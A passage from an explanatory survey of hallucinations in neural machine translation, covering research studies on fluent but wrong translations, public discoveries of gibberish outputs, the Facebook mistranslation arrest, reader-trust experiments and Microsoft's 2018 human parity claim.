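These results mostly supported the switch, because Google had a lot of data for its main languages and many of its users typed short inputs. But they also showed that the switch would harm translations of unfamiliar kinds of text, very long sentences, and words that the network had to guess from their pieces.

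### How often a translation is fluent and wrong

BLEU cannot distinguish a broken but informative translation from a fluent but made-up one, because both share few words with the reference, so Müller and colleagues had a person judge the output. They trained a phrase-based system and a Transformer, the neural design that had by then replaced the one Google launched in 2016, on medical German–English text. They then tested both on the other four kinds of text in Koehn and Knowles's set.

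The gap in BLEU scores on unfamiliar text had closed, with phrase-based systems averaging 11.8 and neural systems 11.7. The neural system scored higher on law (25.3 to 19.8) and lower on software text (17.1 to 21.4).

The lead author then rated translations of 100 random sentences from each kind of text for fluency and adequacy separately, without knowing which system had produced them. Human reference translations were mixed in as a check. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent.

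| | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 2% | 2% |
| Phrase-based | 1% | 4% |
| Neural | 2% | 35% |

The 2% for human references is a rough baseline for errors in the rating or the data. With only one rater, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between 4% and 35% over 400 sentences is far too large to be chance. The phrase-based system also did poorly on unfamiliar text. The rater judged 57% of its translations inadequate, against 84% for the neural system. But the phrase-based system's bad translations were usually also bad English. On the Koran, the rater found 2% of the phrase-based translations fluent and 36% of the neural ones.

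In one example, the German for "But be subtle about it" became "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", followed by a cross-reference to section 5.2. Unfamiliar vocabulary explains only part of this. Software text had the highest share of words missing from the training data, about 20%, yet both systems scored much better on it than on the Koran or subtitles, where the share was about 18%. Müller and colleagues suggest that when the encoder produces vectors unlike any from training, the decoder can behave like an English language model.

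The rate of a third of translations comes from systems tested on text very different from their training text. Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) studied a milder mismatch in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*. They built 36 systems that translated into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. For each language, they trained one phrase-based and one neural system on general text (mostly subtitles, news and UN documents), one of each type on transcripts of TED talks, and one of each type on both. All 36 systems translated the same 1,982 segments from TED talks.

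Because there was so much output, the researchers scored it automatically. For fluency, they used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from the four before it, and set the threshold so that 90% of human-written reference sentences would pass. For adequacy, they compared the output with the reference using BLEU and a measure of how close the words are in meaning. They set those thresholds using deliberately mismatched sentence pairs, so a translation failed only if it was about as far from its reference as a random sentence.

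By this strict standard, every system was fluent but wrong on less than 2% of segments, or fewer than 40. The Chinese neural system trained on general text had the highest rate. It turned a line about crow parents teaching their young into "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed", while the phrase-based system trained on the same data produced "parents also teach their children the skills like this ?". Further training on TED talks lowered the rates.

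Martindale and colleagues consistently found higher rates of fluent but inaccurate translations in neural systems than in phrase-based ones, especially among systems with low BLEU scores. People agreed with only about 61% of the "fluent" labels assigned by the fluency score, so the true rates are probably lower. The researchers also considered whether the score might favour one design. It resembles the language model inside a phrase-based system, so any bias should have made phrase-based output look more fluent and raised that system's count, which makes the higher neural rates more convincing. In all 18 comparisons of systems trained on the same data, the neural system had the higher BLEU score. A developer choosing by BLEU would have picked neural every time and would usually have been right about average quality, but would also have taken on more of the errors that readers are least able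 to see.

The gap between 2% and 35% comes mostly from differences between the tests. General subtitles and news are much closer to a TED talk than medical leaflets are to the Koran, and Martindale's thresholds caught only extreme cases. An overall hallucination rate for "neural translation" therefore means little without the kind of text and the definition used.

### Detached and repetitive hallucinations

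Researchers divide translation hallucinations into two main types. A detached hallucination is a fluent sentence whose content does not come from the source, like the one about renal impairment. An oscillatory hallucination repeats the same words or phrases. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives an example in which a system translated a German sentence about compromise and the term *Aporie* as "Aporia is the name of aporia , which is the name of aporia."

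They also split the detached type by severity. A complaint that bus and underground tickets cost too much, especially in Stockholm, became a statement that a hotel is in the centre of Stockholm, near the station. This translation is strongly rather than fully detached, because it still mentions Stockholm. A sentence about opening the windows of a room and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful", which is fully detached.

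Guerreiro and colleagues did not count a wrong name or an omission as a hallucination, because the output was still based on the source. By that rule, "police stabbed him" is a mistranslation. It misleads the reader much as a hallucination does, but it needs a different fix.

To see how common each type is on clean, familiar text, they trained a Transformer on German–English data and translated 1.3 million unseen sentences. They used several automatic signals to pick 3,415 of the most suspicious translations and had professional translators label them. The translators found 294 hallucinations: 86 repetitive, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached. That is at least one in every 4,400 or so sentences, and seven in ten were detached, the kind that reads as normal English. The translators found nothing wrong with 60% of the suspicious translations, so finding the bad ones automatically was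 still hard.

### Small changes to the input

The first systematic attempt to provoke hallucinations came from Google. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) showed that adding a single word or punctuation mark to a sentence could make its translation unrelated to it. According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of the work, the team took a small version of Google's 2016 design and kept the German test sentences that it translated acceptably. They inserted common, rare and mid-frequency words or punctuation marks at the beginning, middle or end of each sentence and translated it again. They counted a hallucination when the new translation shared almost no words with the original translation.

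At least one of the many insertions caused a hallucination in 73% of the sentences when the system always took the most probable next piece, and in 48% when it kept several partial translations. These percentages are therefore not hallucination rates on ordinary input. A very small Transformer failed on about 15% of the sentences, although it was a slightly worse translator to begin with.

Training on altered copies of every sentence reduced the problem more than any other remedy the team tried, but it protected the system mainly against the kinds of words and positions used in that training.

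Real input often contains accidental changes. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (discussed below) deleted characters at random from an English sentence about an election among Republicans abroad. The Chinese translation read like a notice from a web forum, saying that administrators may keep or delete any comment under their jurisdiction. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) found that an unknown token badly disrupted a Romanian–English system, particularly early in the sentence, while a common Romanian word in the same position had much less effect.

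### Memorised examples

These experiments did not show why only some sentences break. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that the fragile sentences are those the network has memorised.

They trained ten German–English systems, each on a random 101,000 of 160,000 sentence pairs. Every pair was therefore in the training data of some systems and missing from others. The memorisation value of a pair is the difference this made:

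memorisation = (average score on the sentence when trained with it) − (average score when trained without it)

A high value means the system translates the sentence well only if it has seen that exact sentence. Sentence pairs with high values tended to be odd, such as *mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam* ("gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble") at 0.94, or a line of arithmetic.

Raunak and colleagues took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and put each of 30 common words at the front of every sentence. Of the memorised sentences, 51 produced at least one hallucination, against one of the random sentences. Of the 3,000 altered memorised sentences, 431 produced hallucinations, compared with one of the 3,000 others. The gap was smaller with other ways of scoring the translations, at 42 sentences to 2 with BLEU and 8 to 4 with exact matches only. The collection was also small by commercial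 standards. The experiment is good evidence that memorised sentences are fragile, but it did not test whether out-of-domain hallucinations have the same cause.

### Wrong pairs in the training data

Raunak and colleagues' second hypothesis was about hallucinations on unaltered input. Large translation collections come from programs that match web pages in different languages, and some of the matches are wrong. The researchers added 21,000 wrong pairs, about 12% of the total, to the same 160,000 pairs. They built the wrong pairs in four ways and trained one system on each mixture. They then checked the output for 21 German sentences by hand.

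| Wrong pairs added | BLEU on the normal test set | Output for the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| All different German sentences, all different English ones | 33.75 | 7 hallucinations |
| All different German sentences, the same 21 English ones over and over | 33.26 | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training sentence |
| The 21 German sentences, each with 1,000 different English ones | 34.03 | 16 repetitive hallucinations |
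| The 21 German sentences, each with one wrong English sentence 1,000 times | 33.89 | All 21 wrong translations reproduced |

The type of wrong pair largely decided the type of hallucination. If many different sources share one translation, the network learns to write that translation whatever the source is, which produces a detached hallucination. Given the German for "this is an unpleasant situation that we want to avoid in future", this system wrote about a football player who had never experienced such a victory. If one source has many unrelated translations, the decoder has no consistent answer to learn and starts to loop. The proportions are rough because there were only 21 sentences, and the numbers were lower in the English–German direction (3, 2 and 10 hallucinations in the second, third and fourth rows). The last two rows are also a harsher test than the others, because the system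 had seen those very sentences with wrong translations.

BLEU on the normal test set changed by at most 0.4 points for German–English, and three of the four contaminated systems scored slightly higher than the clean one.

Guerreiro's sentences about the Stockholm hotel and the friendly staff look like stock phrases from travel websites, which may well recur in web data paired with many different source sentences. That would fit the third row, though nobody has traced those sentences to the training text.

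Wrong training pairs did much less harm to the old phrase-based design than to the neural one. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, added an equal amount of raw web text to a clean German–English collection. The phrase-based system improved from 24.0 to 25.2 BLEU, while the neural one fell from 27.2 to 17.3. They checked 200 pairs of the web text by hand and found only 23% acceptable. In 41%, the two sentences did not belong together, and others were in the wrong language or untranslated.

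Untranslated pairs, with German on both sides, were by far the most harmful. Adding them at a rate of 5% cut the neural score from 27.2 to 17.6, and at 20% the neural system copied 60% of the test sentences in German instead of translating them. The phrase-based systems copied at most one sentence. A phrase table can tolerate such pairs because it stores a bad match as one more entry with a low probability, and the system usually picks a better entry.

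"More data is better" was a sound rule for phrase-based systems. But a team that replaced only the translation system, and kept its old web data and filtering rules, could have made the new system worse with data that had helped the old one.

### What the network relies on when it hallucinates

Several researchers suspected that a hallucinating system stops using the source and continues from the words it has already written. Some evidence supported this. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) made a system hallucinate by inserting an unknown token into the partly written translation, and found that the system then largely ignored the source. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) lists over-reliance on earlier output among the factors known to be linked to hallucination.

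In these experiments, however, researchers had altered the translation. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on hallucinations that English–Chinese systems produced on their own after misspellings, changed capitals or inserted words in the source. It used a method that traces each prediction back through the network and divides the credit for it among the source words and the words already written, in shares that sum to one.

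The hypothesis failed because the source's share was slightly higher in hallucinations than in normal translations, by about 0.1. An older idea, that the network focuses on the marker at the end of the source sentence when it hallucinates, also failed. The marker received 10.8% of the source's credit in hallucinations and 11.2% in normal translations.

Xu and colleagues also found that when the network hallucinated, it relied on a few source words, mostly near the beginning, and on the same ones throughout the output. In a normal translation, the important source words change as the output progresses. Both patterns are consistent with the network generating a whole sentence from the first few source words.

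To test whether the patterns held for natural errors, the researchers trained a small classifier on these patterns and applied it to translations that bilingual people had labelled. On German–English legal text, it scored 81.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but only 50.7 without the second pattern. The test covered only severe, detached hallucinations in systems trained on standard research data.

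The way a decoder is trained may also contribute to hallucination. In training, it predicts each piece after the correct previous pieces, but in use it builds on its own output, mistakes included. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Koehn and Knowles had suspected something like it in 2017, and Wang and Sennrich (2020) tested it in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They continued training with a method that scores whole translations produced by the system, closely related to the reinforcement learning that Google had left out of its tests on production data. On unfamiliar text, 33–35% of translations were hallucinations, against 1–2% on familiar text, and the extra training reduced the proportion on unfamiliar text by a statistically significant amount. Google's reinforcement learning experiment had measured average ratings on ordinary news,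 so it could not have shown this kind of benefit.

### What later training and data cleaning reduced

These studies tested older systems. Koehn and Knowles tested the generation of networks that Google launched in 2016, and most of the later experiments used research Transformers trained on far less data than a commercial service has.

Several of the faults became much smaller. Better settings removed most of neural systems' disadvantage with small training sets. By 2019 Transformers matched the BLEU scores of phrase-based systems on unfamiliar text, though they still hallucinated far more. Removing mismatched sentence pairs from web data eliminated one direct cause of hallucination, and the error-counting study described earlier confirmed the benefit on a million sentences. Training on varied and slightly damaged input made systems less sensitive to stray words.

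Methods aimed at hallucination itself gave smaller gains. Müller and colleagues trained a system to reconstruct the source from its own translation, so that it would lose less of the meaning, and hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 35% to 29%. Two other methods left the rate at 33% and 37%. Guerreiro and colleagues had more success correcting finished translations. When a detector flagged a translation, the system produced several alternatives with parts of the network randomly switched off, and a scoring program chose the best. Among flagged translations, the share of correct ones rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to a third of its previous level.

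In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) still judged that there had been "very little" progress on reducing hallucinations. Most of the improvement users saw came from better training data and larger systems, which made hallucinations rarer on common kinds of text. The large language models that later took over much of the translation work can hallucinate too.

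## How the public found the errors, and whether readers notice them

Researchers found these errors with test sets, raters and specially trained systems. Outsiders began finding similar errors in Google Translate itself in April 2017 by typing gibberish into it.

### Repeated syllables

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, posted a batch of examples on 15 April in *What a tangled web they weave* on Language Log, the blog where Victor Mair had tried out the Chinese system the previous September. Liberman repeated a few Japanese characters, changing only the length of the input, and listed the English output each time. The characters ュース, which end the Japanese words for both "juice" and "news", gave "Juice", then "News", then "Auspicious". After some rounds of stray syllables, the output was "It is a good thing to see and do", and further repetitions gave advice about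 having a good view of the area.

Readers replied with examples of their own in Thai, Hebrew and Cyrillic letters. A video of one such experiment, with two Japanese characters, drew nearly four million views, according to Business Insider's *4 times Google Translate totally dropped the ball*. Language Log's *More Deep Translation arcana* (2017) lists six posts on the subject between 15 and 28 April.

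Geoffrey Pullum, a grammarian who also wrote for the blog, found the results alarming and asked Liberman to explain them in a message that Liberman quoted in Language Log's *Electric sheep*. Repeating a two-character Thai sequence 18 to 24 times had produced "This is how it is supposed to be", but 25 repetitions produced something different, and 26 something different again. Pullum wrote that most people assume a translation program makes the kind of mistake a person would, such as picking the wrong sense of a word from a dictionary, but that this output came from some very different process. Pullum would not have wanted to stand in a car park where a self-driving car built the same way was being tested.

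Liberman answered that Google's system was a recurrent network, in which each step of the computation feeds into the next. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had shown that such a network can write endless imitation Shakespeare after training on Shakespeare, and imitation encyclopedia articles after training on Wikipedia. Given meaningless input, Google's network could produce text that resembled its training data. The later experiments support most of this explanation, since they suggest that a decoder can behave like a language model when the source text is unlike anything in training. Recurrence is not essential, however, because Transformers are not recurrent and also hallucinate.

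One commenter offered a simpler explanation. The system had never encountered 18 copies of the same sequence, so it returned the most probable translation it could compute, and if it could also give an estimate of how likely that translation was to be correct, the estimate would be very low. Liberman replied that probability was "not really an applicable concept" for such networks. The commenter was closer to the truth, because Google's decoder does compute a probability for every piece it writes. That probability needs some correction before it can serve as a warning, since a long, correct translation also has a tiny overall probability. Google showed its users only the translation, without the probability.

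Another reader objected that Pullum was treating something as dangerous just because he did not understand it. A third defended the inference as a rule of thumb, saying that if a developer's work breaks down in a field you can judge, it probably has similar faults in fields you cannot. The objection has some force, because hardly anyone needs a translation of 18 identical syllables. But Liberman warned that it would be unwise to bet that the same thing could never happen with more normal input, and cited a Language Log reader who had asked Google to translate a list of 30 countries into Spanish. Ten were missing from the translation, Honduras appeared four times, and Guatemala and the United States appeared twice each.

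In Language Log's *The sphere of the sphere is the sphere of the sphere* (2017), a reader asked why only the English output was so well written, when gibberish translated into Polish, German, Czech or Spanish came out as ungrammatical nonsense. Liberman thought this was probably because Google had many times more English training text. If so, people reading English were the least likely to notice that something had gone wrong.

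Gibberish is easy to detect. Liberman pointed out in Language Log's *You need to know something* (2017) that a programmer could make the system notice repeated characters and either comment on them or copy them. Google had not done this by October 2017, and Language Log's *Today's Google Translate poetry* (2018) recorded that repeated Japanese characters still produced sentences about "a certain number of employees" in November 2018. In October 2017, one reader noticed that clicking on the English for alternatives brought up a more literal version, which was ungrammatical garbage. A user could have learned more about the input from that version than from the fluent one.

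### The "prophecies" of 2018

In July 2018 the same behaviour reached the general press, because some of the output sounded like scripture. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* that members of a Reddit forum for odd Google translations had noticed the pattern in the preceding weeks. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, entered "dog" 19 times and had Google translate it from Maori to English. The result began "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and went on to mention the end times and the return of Jesus. Strings of "ag", entered as Somali, produced references to the sons of Gershon and to cubits.

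People on Twitter blamed ghosts and demons. Some Reddit users suspected that the text came from private emails or messages, but Google's spokesman, Justin Burr, denied this. Motherboard also considered whether disgruntled employees or pranksters using the "Suggest an edit" button had planted the sentences. Alexander Rush, who studied machine translation at Harvard, thought Google's quality filters would probably have caught such edits. He believed the neural system was the more likely cause, because its training pushes it to produce something that looks like human language whatever the input.

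Sean Colbath, a senior scientist at BBN Technologies, suggested that the output sounded religious because Google may have relied on the Bible for training. Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have far less translated text than English or Chinese, and the Bible exists in a great many languages. Rush agreed that this could account for some of the output. Burr declined to say whether the training text included religious works. The evidence supports Colbath's explanation but does not prove it. Several of the Somali translations resembled particular verses in Exodus and Numbers, and in the experiment by Koehn and Knowles a system trained on the Koran turned "Look around you" into "Take heed of your own souls". Language Log's readers had found traces of other sources, such as the word "Etymology" beside an "[edit]" link, which looks like text from a wiki page.

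Burr said that nonsense had gone in and nonsense had come out. This describes the old system better than the new one, since a phrase-based translator would have left the unknown words visible, while the neural system turned them into grammatical English. The list of countries had also shown that meaningful input could cause errors. Google removed the example Motherboard sent, but the underlying behaviour remained.

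Gibberish made the fault easy to discover because anyone can tell that 19 copies of "dog" do not mean that Jesus is returning, but people reading the translation of a real message have no such clue.

### A greeting and an arrest

Facebook announced on 3 August 2017 that neural networks now produced all its translations, as Meyer (2017) reported in *AI Techniques Now Power All Facebook Translations*. This was a larger replacement than Google's first releases. Facebook's *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation* reported more than 2,000 translation directions, 4.5 billion translations a day, and an average BLEU increase of 11% over the phrase-based systems. Facebook gave no figures for serious errors.

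The engineers also described how the new system handled unknown words. The network output a placeholder, and a separate step used attention to find the source word it stood for, then looked that word up in a dictionary Facebook had built from its training data. This was how "tmrw" became *mañana*. The dictionary hardly changed BLEU scores but raised Facebook users' ratings of translations.

On 15 October, ten weeks after the announcement, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself with a coffee and a cigarette beside a bulldozer at his workplace in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. His caption was an Arabic greeting that means "good morning", but Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). Attackers had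 used bulldozers before, and police took the caption and the picture together as a threat. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Police realised their mistake while questioning him and released him after a few hours.

A police spokeswoman confirmed to the Times of Israel that officers had arrested the man on suspicion of incitement (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). Haaretz reported that the police had also confirmed the translation error. According to Inquirer's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), however, police confirmed only the mistaken arrest and would not comment on the other details.

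Nobody outside Facebook knows what kind of system produced the error. Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager in the company's language group, apologised to the man and his family in a statement that Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'* printed in full. Ayan said the translation systems had misinterpreted the post and Facebook had taken steps to address the problem, but he did not say what had caused it. IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* (2017) mentioned the August switch alongside the error without showing a connection. If the August announcement was accurate, the translator was neural, but that would not make the error specific to neural systems.

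Liberman asked for an explanation in the Language Log post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), and readers who knew Arabic offered several. The caption was a single colloquial word, roughly "may He give them a morning", short for a longer blessing. Changing one letter gives "slaughter them", and dropping one gives a word that can mean "hurt them". One reader found a rare sense of the original verb in a dictionary, "to attack in the morning". Another suggested that the greeting was more common in speech than in formal Arabic and might not have appeared in the training text. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) presented the one-letter confusion as fact but cited only the Haaretz report.

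Going by Facebook's own description, the word may instead have been missing from the network's vocabulary, and the dictionary step may have supplied a wrong match. A phrase-based system could also have made this error, through a bad entry in its table. The arrest is therefore not a known case of neural hallucination. Even if a network did make the error, mistranslating a one-word caption is a different fault from inventing a sentence.

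The arrest does show how much the harm from a wrong translation depends on whether it makes sense. When a Language Log reader put the same Arabic word into Google Translate, it gave "Become them". This was also wrong, but an officer who read it under a photo of a man with a coffee would have had no threat to act on and some reason to ask an Arabic speaker. "Hurt them" was short, clear and alarming, and the bulldozer seemed to confirm it.

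For *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024), annotators searched translated Arabic tweets about mental health for sentences that were correct English but dangerously different in meaning from the Arabic. Some translations left out a clear statement that the writer wanted to die. The translator also consistently mistranslated one expression as "I want to die and kill you". A user who reads only English would not notice either error, nor would a program that scans translated posts for signs of suicide. In 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, apologised after the word "terrorist" appeared in the profiles of some Palestinian Instagram users, and blamed a bug in automatic translation (Taylor, 2023, *Instagram apologises for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user profiles*).

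### What makes readers lose trust

Like the Israeli officers, most people who use a translator to understand a foreign text cannot read the source. Researchers at the University of Maryland have tested how these readers react to different kinds of error.

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, surveyed adults in the United States online. Each participant read five news passages, supposedly from one translation system, and rated how far they trusted each translation and the system as a whole. They then saw a human translation of the same passage and could revise both ratings. All the passages except the fourth were good translations. The fourth was good for a control group of 29 people, garbled for 32 and misleading (fairly fluent English with the wrong meaning) for 28. Different real systems produced the three versions of the fourth passage from the same original, so the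 topic could not explain any difference between the groups.

The garbled translation reduced people's trust in the system more than the misleading one did. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the garbled passage, then recovered as soon as people saw another good one. After the misleading passage, trust fell by only 0.21, which was not a statistically significant difference from the control group. The researchers had expected the misleading passage to do the most damage, because in an earlier experiment on face recognition, people had lost more trust in a program when they accepted a wrong suggestion than when they rejected one. Seeing the human translation did not lower people's trust in the misleading passage, which averaged 3.00 before they saw the correct version and 3.11 afterwards.

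With 28 people, the true change after the misleading passage could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of 0.8 and a rise of 0.4. Even a fall of 0.8 would be smaller than the drop of 1.19 measured after the garbled passage. But the survey had only one example of each kind of error, and the garbled one also lost some of the meaning. The researchers checked that people had taken in the wrong meaning of the misleading passage, but not that they had understood the human translation well enough to notice the conflict. Participants also had nothing to lose by being wrong. Martindale and Carpuat called it a pilot study, and it supports the modest conclusion that readers react to bad English but may not react to a wrong meaning, even with the right one in front of them.

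*Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) examines what makes a translation convincing. It defines believability as how likely it seems, to someone who cannot read the original, that the translation has the same meaning. Sixty-three salaried translators scored neural translations of 1,976 segments of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. They first rated fluency and believability from the English alone, then saw the source and rated adequacy.

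Believability closely followed fluency, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). Its correlation with adequacy was 0.73, so more believable translations were usually more adequate too. But 22% of the translations that raters scored as inadequate were still believable. The figure was 26% for Arabic, 22% for Korean and 19% for Farsi. The Arabic system had by far the most training data and the best BLEU score, and the researchers suggest that more data may improve the English enough to make the remaining errors more convincing. But the Korean system was the weakest and still had a higher share than the Farsi one, and three languages are too few to establish a trend.

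Meaning also affected which translations the raters believed. They rejected grammatical sentences with absurd content, such as one in which the speaker's son was a vending machine, and accepted some clumsy ones that fitted the context. One talk described a film called *Sputnik* that escaped a fire because the negative was downtown. The translation "'putnik' was an interactive film" was believable but wrong. Another, "sputnik was downtown, didn't look, never touched", kept the important facts, but the raters found it hard to believe.

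The 22% is not the share of all neural output that would mislead people. A translation counted as inadequate if it scored below the raters' own average, so about half of all translations were bound to fall into that group. The researchers also chose systems they expected to make many fluent errors, and trained translators may judge believability differently from ordinary users. The 2018 paper is a better guide to how common such errors were. Of the 43,911 segments that systems submitted to the 2016 WMT competition, 434, or about 1%, were misleading.

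### Deciding on the basis of a translation

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people act on translations, which ratings of trust do not show. At a language museum in Washington, D.C., 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. In each of four rounds, they saw a Spanish message with an English translation, judged the translation, chose which of two photos matched the message, and then learned whether they were right. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained the same kind of error, which varied between groups.

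Some errors were mistakes in English that did not affect the choice of photo. Others changed the meaning harmlessly, and a third kind pointed to the wrong photo. For example, a Spanish sentence meaning "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The right photo showed a floor covered in characters, and the wrong one showed a wall of handwritten notes.

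The 36 visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error, and the errors did not make their choices worse. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed the bad English but not the wrong meanings. The 63 who knew none did not reliably notice any errors, even faults in the English that other English speakers had spotted when the researchers tested the material. Both groups with less Spanish chose the wrong photo more often when the translation pointed to it, and the type of error did not significantly affect people's confidence. Xiao and colleagues concluded that people without Spanish relied on bad translations because they could not judge them and had nothing else to go on, not because they were sure the translations were right. People who had lost points through a misleading translation were more likely to say that they had compared the English with the Spanish, but this did not help those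 who knew little Spanish.

Afterwards, visitors rated how willing they were to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 2.81 for those who had seen bad English, 2.90 for those misled by an error, and 3.00 for those who had seen a harmless change of meaning. The gaps are small, but the last group was significantly more willing than either of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. These results help to explain the 2018 survey. A fluent error reduced trust once people learned that it had led them to a wrong answer, but readers outside an experiment rarely find this out.

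The researchers wrote or provoked the errors themselves, participants had only a game at stake, and people who volunteer for a study in a language museum may read more carefully than most. Real users might therefore notice even fewer errors.

### The warning that garbled text gave

Garbled output had acted as a rough warning for people who could not read the source. The new design removed part of that warning, judging by Müller and colleagues' ratings of medical systems on unfamiliar text. Only about 7% of the phrase-based system's inadequate translations (4 of every 57) could pass as reasonable English, against about 42% of the neural system's (35 of every 84). A reader given an inadequate translation was therefore about six times as likely to see little sign of the problem if it came from the neural system.

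Clumsy wording was often a false alarm, because a phrase-based system could keep the meaning and still produce bad English, as in the *Sputnik* sentence that the raters disbelieved. Bad wording could also obscure the meaning. In the 2018 survey, half of the people who had understood every other passage gave the wrong answer about the garbled one. Some readers miss clumsy wording altogether, as some of the museum visitors without Spanish did, although those errors were milder than the word salad or untranslated words of the old systems. Readers were better off with the new system for most sentences, but worse off when it made a fluent error and they had no second source to check.

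If trust falls after clumsy sentences but hardly changes after wrong ones, then ratings, complaints and the number of returning users mainly measure how well a company's translations read. Facebook reported higher user ratings for its dictionary, but these may have reflected better translations or only the disappearance of visibly untranslated words. Ratings from people who could not read the source would not distinguish the two.

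Developers could try to put back a warning of some other kind, and Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine sending translated COVID-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant judged 20 translations, half of which contained errors serious enough to need a bilingual person's review. They first decided from the English and Spanish alone whether the translation was safe to share. They then decided again with one of four aids:

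| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish | 65% | 10.0% |
| A language model's written assessment | 69% | 13.3% |
| The Spanish translated back into English | 72% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered from the original and from the back-translation | 77% | 7.8% |

Guessing would have been right half the time. The highlights were the only aid that did not significantly improve decisions, and they marked words in a language the participants could not read. The language model's written assessment scored almost as well as the table of questions for trust and helpfulness, but it led more people to abandon a correct decision. The two aids that let people compare English with English worked best. People were still significantly better at approving good translations than at catching bad ones with every aid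 except the written assessment.

This study used artificial errors in one language pair. Its participants could also read the original, an advantage the officers in the West Bank lacked. A back-translation of a foreign post would be in the language the reader does not know.

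## Microsoft's 2018 human parity claim and what better tests showed

People who cannot read the source language depend on the developer to test a translation system properly. In March 2018, sixteen months after Google's public launch, Microsoft's paper *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues) reported that raters scored the company's best system as highly as professional translators. The result meant either that neural translation had caught up with people or that the usual test had become too weak to judge it.

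### What Microsoft claimed

Hassan and colleagues defined human parity on a set of test sentences as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for a system's translations and their scores for human translations. They added that a system at parity can still make mistakes, and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

The test used Chinese news sentences from the 2017 round of WMT, the annual translation competition. The competition's own English translation contained known errors, and Microsoft commissioned a new one, telling the translators to work from scratch. Bilingual crowd workers, paid for small online tasks, saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English gave the meaning. Microsoft slipped in deliberately damaged translations and discarded the scores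 of workers who did not notice them. Six rounds of rating produced at least 25,200 scores, and the averages below come from three rounds on the same sentences.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| New human translation | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 |
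| Microsoft's public translator, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The half-point difference between the research system and the new human translation was not significant, so the system met the definition of parity. But the result depended on which human translation Microsoft chose. Against WMT's own translation, the same test would have shown the machine to be better than people. Microsoft's public translator was also a different system, and it scored 13 points lower. The research system combined nine networks, each of which proposed eight translations, and a scoring program chose among them.

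Another weakness of the definition is that a noisy test can miss a real difference, so less reliable raters make parity easier to reach. Microsoft's own evaluation shows some sign of this noise. Nearly the same raters scored the same sentences in three rounds, and they put the corrected Google output significantly below the top group in one round and level with it in the other two.

### Re-tests with professional translators and whole articles

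Microsoft published its translations and ratings, so other researchers could check the claim within months. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) noticed that only half of the 2,001 test sentences had originally been written in Chinese. WMT's organisers had translated the other half from English, so Microsoft's system was translating it back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the originally Chinese half had a 13% more varied vocabulary.

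Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences. The raters worked through each article in order and could see the sentences before and after. A statistical method turned their 6,675 pairwise judgements into scores, where higher is better:

| Original language of the sentence | Human | Microsoft | Google |
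|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| English | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |

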